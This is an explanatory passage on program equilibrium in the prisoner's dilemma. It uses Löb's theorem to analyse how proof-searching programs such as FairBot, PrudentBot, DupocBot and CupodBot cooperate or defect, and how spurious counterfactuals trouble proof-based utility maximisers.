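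Most people find this convincing. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument (*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016). Critch had also got it wrong. About 100 computer science graduate students and faculty discussed a version of it in small groups for five minutes, and about 95% predicted defection (Critch, Dennis and Russell, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, 2022).

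Two FairBots both cooperate if a proof of cooperation exists, and both defect if none exists. A theorem of logic determines which case holds. For matching programs that use a reflective oracle, whether they cooperate has no single answer.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. If PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true" (in symbols, □S → S), then PA proves S.

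By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □S → S only if it can also prove S, even though □S → S seems to mean only that PA's proofs can be trusted. If S is the false statement 0 = 1, then □S → S means that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, and so that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

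The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, by a method similar to quining. The sentence, Ψ (psi), is:

> If Ψ is provable, then S.

Assume that PA proves □S → S. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Ψ is provable.
2. Then PA proves "if Ψ is provable, then S", because this is the same statement as Ψ.
3. PA also proves that Ψ is provable, because it can verify any proof of Ψ.
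4. Combining these two results, PA proves S.
5. By the assumption, S is then true.
6. We have now shown that if Ψ is provable, then S is true. This is Ψ itself, and every step was one that PA can carry out, so PA proves Ψ.
7. PA can verify this proof, so it proves that Ψ is provable. Together with Ψ, this gives a proof of S.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If S has a proof, FairBot will eventually find it and cooperate, making S true. PA can establish this from FairBot's code, so PA proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. Both FairBots therefore find a proof, cooperate, and get 2 each.

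The proof needs only the fact that each program's search would succeed if there were a proof to find, which is clear from the code without running it. The argument for defection wrongly assumes that the proof must follow each search in turn.

The same method can't produce a proof that both programs defect. FairBot defects only when it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, so a proof of defection would not cause it to defect. Barasz and colleagues point out that cooperation has the advantage because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof.

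This argument relies on the opponent being an exact copy. Barasz and colleagues call that "a tidy logical accident" and give a second argument for two different implementations of FairBot. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". From the two programs' code, PA proves that □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each part, so both programs would cooperate. PA therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves "A and B". The argument still works if the programs differ in spacing or are written in different programming languages.

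The programs don't have to use the same formal system. One FairBot could use PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other could use PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. These systems contradict each other, but both include everything in PA, and PA is enough to prove that the two programs cooperate.

### Can an opponent exploit FairBot?

FairBot cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates. If the formal system is sound, the opponent then does cooperate, so FairBot never gets 0. It gets 1 against DefectBot and 2 against CooperateBot.

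An opponent gets at most 2 by cooperating with FairBot and at most 1 by defecting. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the same result for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

Without soundness, FairBot loses this protection. One example is the FairBot whose system includes the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. An opponent could search for a PA proof of 0 = 1 with no time limit and cooperate only if it finds one. FairBot's system proves that this opponent cooperates, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including 0 = 1. FairBot therefore cooperates, but the opponent's search never ends, which counts as defection under the rules, so FairBot gets 0.

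### PrudentBot

Like grounded FairBot, FairBot gets only 2 against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a real fault, as Filan does. They point out that, with suitable payoffs, a cold virus that doesn't mutate into something worse is a CooperateBot, yet nobody with a cold would cooperate with it by infecting their friends.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, makes a second check:

```
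prudentbot(opponent):
    if PA proves that opponent(prudentbot) = C
       and PA+1 proves that opponent(DefectBot) = D: return C
    else: return D
```

The second condition tests whether the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. CooperateBot would not, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. PrudentBot still cooperates with its own copy and with FairBot, and it is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

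PA+1 is PA with one extra axiom, that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs it to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so proving that PA lacks a particular proof would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, FairBot and other PrudentBots would fail the second one, and PrudentBot would defect against its own copy.

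*Modal agents* are programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about how the opponent acts towards them and towards simpler programs. Barasz and colleagues prove that such an agent needs some test of its opponent against a third program if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent considers only how the opponent acts towards the agent itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot will find this proof and cooperate, and PA can prove that too. The agent then has the same information about FairBot as about CooperateBot, namely that each provably cooperates with it, so it must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

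No program, including PrudentBot, is best against every opponent, because somebody could always write an opponent that punishes it in particular. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. Barasz and colleagues still think PrudentBot is good enough in practice, since programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally.

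### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as written would not work on a real computer, because its search never ends if there is no proof to find. A practical version needs a limit, k, on the length of the proofs it considers. This program is DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation":

```
dupocbot(k, opponent):
    for every text of at most k characters:
        if the text proves that opponent(dupocbot(k)) = C: return C
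    return D
```

DupocBot always halts. If k is tiny, it can't find any proofs, so it defects even against CooperateBot. If k is large enough, it finds the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, and so cooperates too.

Two copies cooperate only if the proof that they will fits within k characters. Each step in the proof of Löb's theorem adds length, and a proof that another proof is valid may be considerably longer than the original. The statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy" also contains the number k, so the proof gets longer as k rises.

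Critch solved this with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let S(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the formal system proves, for all k above some value, that if S(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then S(k) is true. Then there is a threshold above which every S(k) has a proof of at most k characters. If S(k) is "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy", the condition holds because DupocBot cooperates whenever it finds such a proof. Two copies therefore cooperate once k is large enough.

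The proof fits within the limit because it has to include the number k but doesn't have to repeat the search through all texts of k characters. A million takes 20 digits to write in binary and a billion takes 30, so raising the limit a thousandfold adds little to the proof's length. A simulating program with a time limit doesn't have this advantage.

Critch extended the result to programs with different code and different limits on proof length. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and must allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code. Any two such programs cooperate if their limits are high enough.

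The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, and suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak formal system, and tabulating the smallest k at which the programs cooperate.

### Why the more generous program does worse

Critch, Dennis and Russell also studied DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection"). It searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. CupodBot never exploits anyone, because it defects only against opponents that provably defect. But it can be exploited if k, its limit on proof length, is too low. With k = 10, it cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because ten characters are too few to prove anything about DefectBot. With k = 1 billion, it finds a proof and defects.

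Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more generous than DupocBot. A proof that they defect would make both of them defect, so the bounded Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists when k is large. Two CupodBots therefore get 1 each, while two of the more suspicious DupocBots get 2 each.

Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations about to open their internal rules to one another should first adopt a policy of cooperating when they have good evidence that the other side will. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither knows enough to be sure that the other will defect, in which case more information could cause them to defect.

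Another program, CIMCIC, looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too, and cooperates if it finds one. For large k, CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot and with another CIMCIC, even though each CIMCIC's cooperation depends on the other's. Its counterpart, DIMCID, defects if it can prove that if it cooperates, its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues set DIMCID against CooperateBot as an easy exercise, and their answer was mutual cooperation.

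Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026 that this answer is wrong, and that DIMCID defects against every program if k is large enough. In formal logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove that if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects. DIMCID defects when it finds a proof of that conditional. So a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, whatever the opponent does, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

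### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. They couldn't argue from symmetry, even though the two programs look like mirror images, because swapping C and D in a program's code does not swap them inside the proof checker.

Duclaux and colleagues removed the obstacle by specifying a formal system in full. It consists of PA, a name for each of the two actions, and an axiom that one name stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the two names throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

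DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program, and the statement it tries to prove, into the other's. So with the same limit k, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because DupocBot is unexploitable. Both searches therefore fail for every value of k, and each program takes its default action: DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

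Duclaux and colleagues wrote all their results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and language models wrote most of the rest of the roughly 159,000 lines of code in about two months. Lean checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, so a reader needs to examine only the ten basic definitions and the theorem statements. The code includes a proof of the bounded Löb's theorem for this system. This proof doesn't need Critch and colleagues' assumption that checking a proof takes a second proof whose length grows only in proportion to the length of the first.

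The researchers worked out the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's game with its own copy. The other nine depend on an open problem about how hard it is to prove that a search has failed. A successful search produces a short proof that anyone can check, but showing that no proof of up to k characters exists may take more than k characters.

This is a serious problem for a PrudentBot with a length limit. To cooperate with DupocBot, it has to prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which requires proving that DupocBot's proof search fails. The unlimited PrudentBot avoids a similar difficulty by using the stronger system PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues note that limited proofs offer no such stronger system, only a higher limit. Nobody yet knows whether a PrudentBot with the same limit for both of its checks cooperates with DupocBot, or even with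 its own copy.

The table gives each program's payoff, assuming that any length limit is large.

| Program | Against its copy | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| CupodBot | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| PrudentBot, unlimited proofs | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| PrudentBot, limited proofs | 1 or 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

### When one program proves and the other simulates

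Programmers who don't communicate may choose different designs. Oesterheld (2022) shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot, CIMCIC, grounded FairBot and a slightly modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another. When any of them plays CliqueBot, both programs defect.

Löb's theorem also explains why FairBot and grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. Let S be "grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If S is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. Grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move, so it cooperates too, and S is true. PA can prove that if S is provable, then S is true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S.

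The original PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so no such proof exists. PrudentBot would therefore defect against grounded FairBot, which would usually defect too. Oesterheld's modified version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.05, any θ up to 0.95 works.

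Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length, so these results don't settle what a PrudentBot with limited proofs would do.

### Could anyone prove such things about a neural network?

The programs so far are a few lines long, whereas a modern AI system may contain a neural network with billions of parameters. Proving that such a network will cooperate may be infeasible. Even for short programs, trying every text in order to find a proof is hopeless, because 100 printable characters can form 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of just 50 characters.

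The researchers largely accept this. Barasz and colleagues say they have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible but have not shown that it is practical. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their programs do by proving theorems about them, because running the searches would take too long. They also acknowledge a large gap between these programs and neural networks. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes simulation as the more practical approach.

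Critch and colleagues reply that programs can search more efficiently. The order in which DupocBot tries the texts doesn't affect the result. If it tried the proof of cooperation first, two copies would finish in a fraction of a second. Existing software for finding proofs uses shortcuts, and Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots using such software could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

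A simpler argument could also shorten the proofs. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor, and reports proofs that are roughly three times more efficient. Let E be "everyone in the group cooperates". Each program cooperates if it can prove the conditional "if E is provable, then E is true". The argument has two stages:

1. Suppose E is provable. The conditional is then provable too, because a conditional with a true second part is true. Every program therefore finds a proof of the conditional and cooperates, which makes E true.
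2. The first stage is itself a proof of the conditional. The programs can find this proof, so they all cooperate.

This argument needs no sentence that refers to itself, and it works for groups of more than two.

Shorter proofs and faster searches don't make a neural network easier to analyse, but designers might be able to make their programs easier to verify. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, so an opponent whose code is too tangled to verify gains nothing by being disposed to cooperate. A designer could put the decision in a short program that the network can't override, so that others would need to prove something only about that program. This would work for a decision that a short rule can settle, but not for one that requires the network's judgement.

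Programs might also be able to cooperate without proof that their opponent is certain to. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 0.95. But this version still needs a proof, and a proof about a neural network's probability of cooperating may be just as hard to find.

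A more radical change would be to give up formal proof. Critch and colleagues think other kinds of reasoning could have the same effect, as long as an agent can represent its own chains of reasoning and the resources they use. Levine mentions *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It is uncertain whether the cooperation argument would still work. According to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Löb's theorem fails in theories of this kind, but a version of Payor's lemma may still hold. The post's author has since expressed reservations about it.

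### Does FairBot maximise utility?

The code of FairBot, DupocBot and CupodBot contains no payoffs, which is why Duclaux and colleagues could swap C and D without changing anything else.

FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. It is not a simple utility maximiser, because a simple utility maximiser with the same proof would defect to gain the extra unit.

Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their moves at the same moment. Since neither output affects the other, a causal decision theorist could argue that either program would do better to print D. Critch replies that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, because FairBot would then have proved something false. So no opponent of FairBot can get the payoff of 3, however it decides.

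This reply gives a programmer who expects to face FairBot a good reason to submit a program that cooperates. But FairBot follows a fixed rule, to cooperate if its opponent provably does, and doesn't compare the available payoffs. The programmer has to know that this rule does well in the prisoner's dilemma. In games with several good outcomes, the programmer would also have to decide which one to aim for, and Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot don't resolve conflicts over that choice.

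CIMCIC comes a little closer to maximising, because it checks what would follow from its own cooperation. But it doesn't compare that with what would follow from defecting, and it has no payoffs to compare. A utility maximiser that relied on proofs would have to work out its payoff from each action, then choose the action with the higher payoff.

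## Can a utility maximiser cooperate by proving what follows from its own choice?

Slepnev, who first showed that two FairBots cooperate, also designed a program that does compare payoffs. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), he describes a search for proofs of the form "if I output a, my payoff is u":

```
proof_maximiser(game):
    for every text up to a length limit:
        if the text proves "if I output a, my payoff is u": record (a, u)
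    return the action with the highest recorded payoff
```

The program takes as input the source code of the whole game, including the payoff table, the opponent and the program itself. It makes no separate forecast of the opponent's move, so any facts about the opponent that it uses must come from the proofs.

### Comparing 2 with 1

Suppose the opponent is an exact copy. PA can prove that two runs of one program on one input have the same output, without working out what that output is. Combined with the payoff table, this gives short proofs of two statements:

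- If I cooperate, my copy cooperates, and my payoff is 2.
- If I defect, my copy defects, and my payoff is 1.

The program compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. The simple utility maximiser never makes this comparison, because it uses the same forecast for both actions. The program also avoids a regress, because neither proof depends on which action it will choose.

Against CooperateBot, the program proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3, so it defects. Against DefectBot, it compares 0 with 1 and defects again. PrudentBot gets the same results by following a rule written for the prisoner's dilemma, whereas the proof-based maximiser responds to the payoffs. If mutual cooperation yielded only 0.5, the maximiser would defect against its copy, while CliqueBot would still cooperate with its own.

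In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein work through an example with the same payoffs as here. Their program considers the outcomes from best to worst and stops at the first one that some action provably leads to. Neither action provably leads to 3, but cooperating provably leads to 2, so the program cooperates. Nobody has to tell it where its copy is, because a proof about the game's code takes the copy into account. The copy could be written in another programming language, as long as PA can prove that the two programs always give the same output.

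This version needs an oracle, since the program must determine that no proof exists for one outcome before it moves on to the next. It can also fail against opponents that search for proofs about it, because PA may be too weak to prove what they will do.

### Taking $1 instead of $10

The two useful statements have proofs, but the program might find less useful ones first. *Decision Theories* illustrates this danger with a program closely related to Slepnev's, which it calls *naive decision theory*. This program searches for one provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff. If it can't find a payoff for every action, it plays a Nash equilibrium.

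Consider a game with no opponent, in which one action pays $1 and the other pays $10. The program ought to take the $10. But suppose that, for the $1 action, it first checks whether it can prove a payoff of 1, and for the $10 action, it first checks whether it can prove a payoff of 0. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out the following argument for a similar game:

1. Suppose PA proves that the program takes the $1.
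2. Then PA also proves that the program doesn't take the $10.
3. PA therefore proves "if I take the $10, I get 0", because a conditional with a false first part is true.
4. The program finds this proof, compares 1 with 0, and takes the $1.
5. So if PA proves that the program takes the $1, the program does take it. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the program takes the $1.

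PA is sound, so the program takes the $1. (The "UDT" in the title stands for updateless decision theory, which the philosopher's term "decision theory" makes sound grander than the program is: it was an attempt to say precisely how an agent should choose when other programs' behaviour depends on its own code.)

Every statement the program proved is true. It doesn't take the $10, so "if I take the $10, I get 0" is true in the logician's sense, and so is "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars". A statement that is true only because the program doesn't take the action is called a *spurious counterfactual*. *Spurious Counterfactuals* describes the resulting low valuations as self-fulfilling, because they can be proved only if they lead the program to reject the action. The program can't be misled in this way about the action it does take, because a statement giving the wrong payoff for that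 action would be false, and a sound system can't prove false statements.

Step 4 works only if PA can prove which proof the program would find first. Without that condition, the same argument would also prove that the program takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen concludes that knowing its own search order is dangerous for such a program.

### The same fault against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, a search order that seems cautious is enough to prevent cooperation. Suppose that, for each action, the maximiser first checks whether it can prove that its opponent will defect. As with DIMCID, a proof that the program defects would also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The program would then value cooperating at 0 and defecting at 1, so it would defect. By Löb's theorem, a proof that the program defects does exist, so both copies defect and get 1.

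Now suppose the program first checks whether its opponent will cooperate. "If I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" has a genuine proof, so the program values cooperating at 2. PA could prove "If I defect, my opponent cooperates" only if it also proved that the program doesn't defect. But the program would then value defecting at 3 and defect, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, it therefore has no such proof. The program then finds that defecting is worth 1, so both copies cooperate.

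These two maximisers have the same payoffs and the same information about their opponents, and differ only in which of two questions they try to answer first.

### Causing the fault on purpose

Someone else can exploit this weakness. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev considers an agent that can take $5 or $10 and accepts proofs from an adviser. The agent checks each proof and acts on it only if it is valid. The adviser searches for a proof of one particular claim, X:

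> If the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it doesn't take the $5, it gets at most 5.

If X has a proof, the adviser will find it and give it to the agent, who will take the $5. The first half of X is then true because of the game's payoffs, and the second half is true because the agent took the $5. So if X is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem X is therefore provable. The agent takes the $5 because of a valid proof.

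Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these programs with Slepnev, pointed out in a comment on *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that the adviser differs from an honest one only in ignoring unwanted proofs. Ignoring them is enough to make its target conclusion true.

The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose the game runs a long calculation before paying out the $10. The genuine proof that the $10 pays more has to work through the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it because it relies on the agent never taking the $10. A program that tries the shortest proofs first may find the spurious one first.

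The game itself could cause the problem. One commenter proposed a game that searches for a proof that the player will take the $5 and, if it finds one, pays nothing for any other action. *Decision Theories* accepts this as proof that a game can mislead a program with an honest search, although Slepnev questioned one of the steps.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent would find it harder to defect and still make the maximiser cooperate. The maximiser would have to value cooperating at 0, which is correct, and defecting at less than 0. A program can't value defecting at less than 1 if it proves only what its opponent will do and then looks up the payoff in a table it can trust. *Decision Theories* suggests this precaution but notes that somebody has to supply the table and that the program may still defect against its copy.

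### Some repairs

The most obvious repair, forbidding the program to prove anything about its own output, cannot be fully enforced. The program might prove a statement about numbers that happens to encode its output, with no sign that it has. *Decision Theories* points out that no program can recognise every such encoding.

Slepnev's 2010 program avoids the fault by collecting all the proofs within its length limit and using the highest payoff it finds. If there were a short proof that the program doesn't take the $10, it would also find a proof that taking the $10 pays a million dollars. It would then take the $10, contradicting the first proof. So there is no such short proof, and if the limit is high enough, the program finds the real payoffs and acts on them.

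*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes a similar program that proves lower bounds, such as "if I output a, my payoff is at least u", and takes the action with the highest bound. If the proofs are sound, the program's payoff will be at least that bound. Against a copy, it can prove that its payoff is at least 2 if it cooperates. Two copies can both get at least 2 only if they both cooperate, so they do.

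Both programs rely on a limit. In his next version, Slepnev called the limit a "magic constant", because the game doesn't determine how high it should be. The lower-bound program fails if it has no limit and instead asks an oracle for the highest provable payoff. Suppose PA proves that the program gives up without choosing an action. Then every payoff is provable for every action, so there is no highest one, and the program does give up. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the program gives up.

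Another idea is to have the program take every action with some small probability, so that it can never prove that it won't take a particular action. Slepnev replied that the copies would then need to share their random numbers. Suppose two copies cooperate except for a 1% chance of picking a move at random, independently of each other. When one defects at random, the other still cooperates 99.5% of the time. Defecting therefore seems to yield an average of 2.99 and cooperating 1.99, so the program defects again. Shared random numbers would solve this, but the programmer would have to identify all the copies in advance, which the proofs were supposed to make unnecessary.

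### Playing chicken

Nesov's repair is to do at once anything that one can prove one won't do. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), in which Slepnev presents it, calls this "playing chicken with the universe":

```
chicken_maximiser(game):
    for each action a:
        if PA proves that I don't output a: return a
    for each action a:
        find u such that PA proves "if I output a, my payoff is u"
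    return the action with the highest u
```

If PA is sound, the first loop never returns anything, because returning an action a would falsify PA's proof that the program doesn't take a. The loop is there to guarantee that PA can't rule out any of the program's actions.

Against a copy, PA proves that cooperating pays 2. If it also had a spurious proof that cooperating pays 0, the two together would prove that the program doesn't cooperate, since it can't get both payoffs. The first loop would then return C, contradicting the proof. So 2 is the only provable payoff for cooperating, and by the same argument 1 is the only one for defecting. The program therefore cooperates, whatever order it searches in. It needs an oracle because the first loop has to establish that certain proofs don't exist.

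Benson-Tilsen proved that programs that check possible payoffs in a known order can't avoid something like this rule. If the programmer knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, starting from the highest possible payoff for every action is the only order that guarantees the best action. If a program using that order could prove that it won't take an action, it would assign that action the highest payoff and take it, as the chicken rule requires. This is why Soares and Fallenstein's best-to-worst search works.

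Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory. The program seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge, and it might delete the rule if it could edit its code. It is also unclear how to extend the rule to programs that use probabilities. Such a program must calculate its expected payoff given an action it may be certain not to take, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined.

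The protection also covers only the program's own choices. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using their method to find the best action for a different program that always picks the lowest of three payoffs. PA proves that this program never picks the middle payoff, so it also proves that picking it would lead to the best outcome. If the method considers the middle option before the highest, it recommends the middle one.

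### Misleading proofs that remain

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a misleading statement that one possible test for spurious counterfactuals would miss. The test treats "if P, then Q" as spurious when the easiest way to prove it is to disprove P, but the misleading statement has a different kind of proof. In the example, action 2 pays 5, while action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The program takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 would pay it 10.

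Assuming that PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do, action 1 seems to be worth 10. Yet PA can prove that if the program takes action 1, it gets 0:

1. Suppose the program takes action 1. Then it has found a proof that action 1 would pay 10.
2. PA can verify that the program found this proof, so PA also proves that the program takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the program gets 10, and so that PA is consistent.
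4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent PA could prove that. So PA is inconsistent, and the program gets 0.

The program takes action 2 and gets 5. The chicken rule wouldn't help, because PA has no proof that the program avoids action 1. Such a proof would show that PA can't prove some statement, and therefore that PA is consistent.

A related problem affects near-copies in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two chicken maximisers differ only in the first loop, where one checks D first and the other checks C first. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and each program would return whichever action it checked first, so the first would defect and the second would cooperate. PA can't rule this case out, because it can't prove its own consistency. The second program would get 0 from cooperating in this case, so it can't prove that cooperating yields 2, and the pair fails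 to cooperate.

Extra spaces in the code would not disrupt cooperation here, although they would with CliqueBot. Swapping the order of two checks that never have any effect does disrupt it. Slepnev claimed the result only for identical programs with identical payoffs, and the discussion of his post treats different payoffs as a much harder problem.

### Asking how the opponent treats simpler players

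The programs in the 2012 tournament series are designed to avoid spurious counterfactuals by not reasoning about what follows from their own output. Each program works out what the opponent would do against various simpler players, then imitates the simple player that does best. The aim was to formalise *timeless decision theory*, Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as if it were choosing the output of every run of its decision procedure.

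The first version considers only players that always make the same move, which in the prisoner's dilemma are CooperateBot and DefectBot. A copy of the program defects against both, since defecting scores higher against any fixed move. The program therefore values cooperating at 0 and defecting at 1, and defects. These values are correct for the two bots, but CooperateBot's payoff is a poor guide to what the program itself would get by cooperating, because the copy doesn't treat the program and CooperateBot alike.

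The same gap can cost the program money in Newcomb's problem. A predictor may be able to analyse a simple player that always takes one box, but not this more complicated program. The program would then copy the simple player, take one box, and find it empty. The series adds a check that the opponent will treat the real program at least as well as it treated the simple player. This makes the program safe, but it still defects against its copy.

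The second version also considers players that predict the opponent's move and respond to it. With two moves, there are four possible rules for responding. The table shows how each would fare against a copy of the program.

| Simple player's rule | Copy's move | Simple player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | 1 |
| Do what the opponent does | Cooperate | 2 |
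| Do the opposite of what the opponent does | Defect | 0 |

The copy cooperates with the matching player because it can get 2 by cooperating but only 1 by defecting. Matching is the best rule, so the program tries to imitate it. In effect, it offers to cooperate if its opponent does, although the two exchange no messages. To check that its opponent will accept, it then looks for a proof that the real program would also get at least 2.

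Each copy's check depends on the other copy passing its own check. As with two FairBots, Löb's theorem is supposed to guarantee that both checks succeed, so both copies cooperate. Against CooperateBot, the best rule is to always defect, for a payoff of 3. DefectBot can't exploit the program, because no offer gets the program more than 1 against DefectBot.

However, the post that presents this argument opens with a warning that the main result, as written, is flawed. Its author first thought the flaw fatal, then found a fix and promised to repair the post. The warning doesn't identify the flaw, but a note credited to Nesov describes a problem with the check: a proof may exist that the program hasn't found, so a failed search doesn't show whether to keep looking. The note suggests using an oracle, searching forever, or establishing how long the shortest proof is and searching at least that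 far. Critch later did the last of these for DupocBot. The tournament program is therefore best regarded as a promising design with an incomplete published proof.

It also insists on the best offer that its opponent would accept from a simple player. Two such programs that prefer different deals may reach no deal, even if each would have accepted less.

### Splitting ten dollars

Copies in the prisoner's dilemma don't disagree over the best deal, because mutual cooperation is the only good outcome they can both reach. Slepnev used a bargaining game to show what happens to a maximiser when such disagreements can arise. Two programs read each other's code, and each asks for a whole number of dollars. If the requests add up to $10 or less, each program gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

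Against its copy, an ideal proof-based maximiser proves that the two requests will be equal. It would get 5 by asking for 5 and nothing by asking for 6, so it asks for 5. Against a program that always asks for 9, it proves that it would get 1 by asking for 1 and nothing by asking for more, so it asks for 1 and its opponent gets 9.

Both choices maximise the program's payoff against the opponent it faces. But a programmer who expects to meet the maximiser gets 5 by submitting another maximiser and 9 by submitting "always ask for 9", so two maximisers are not a program equilibrium. A programmer can't gain this way in the prisoner's dilemma, because the maximiser defects against a program that ignores its opponent, whereas in the bargaining game the maximiser's best response is to give way.

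A program that always asks for 5 does worse than the maximiser against "always ask for 9", because it gets nothing and the maximiser gets 1. Yet two programs that always ask for 5 are an equilibrium, since no program can get more than 5 against either of them.

One reply to Slepnev was that it matters why the opponent demands 9. If its programmer chose 9 after working out that the maximiser would give way, the maximiser's way of responding helped to cause the demand, and a good decision theory should account for that. If the demand has nothing to do with the maximiser, taking the remaining dollar is sensible. The person who made this reply couldn't turn it into a program. The opponent's code just returns 9 in both cases, so a program would also need information about how its opponent came to be written.

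A maximiser that takes the opponent's code as given treats the 9 as fixed. But the programmer has to submit a program before the opponent's code is settled, so the 9 may result from submitting a maximiser.

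## Does a utility maximiser cooperate if it treats its own choice as evidence?

A proof-based maximiser cooperates with its copy only after proving that the copy will match its move. A program that assigns a high probability to a match, without proving it, can use that probability directly to calculate its expected payoffs.

Let p be the probability that the opponent makes the same move as the program, whichever move the program makes. Cooperating yields 2 if the moves match and 0 if they don't. Defecting yields 1 if they match and 3 if they don't. The expected payoffs are

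- for cooperating: 2p
- for defecting: p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if p is above 3/4. Against an exact copy, p is 1, so the program compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and it cooperates. If p is 0.9, it compares 1.8 with 1.2 and still cooperates. If p is 0.7, it compares 1.4 with 1.6 and defects. The program has no concern for its copy and no special rule about copies. It picks the action with the higher expected payoff, as a simple utility maximiser does, but its forecast of the other player's choice depends on its own action.

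The threshold depends on the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma describes games in which each player either lets the other receive an amount m or takes a smaller amount t. The payoff table used here has m = 2 and t = 1. The threshold for such games is (m + t)/(2m), so if m is $1,000,000 and t is $1,000, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the chance of a match is above 50.05%.

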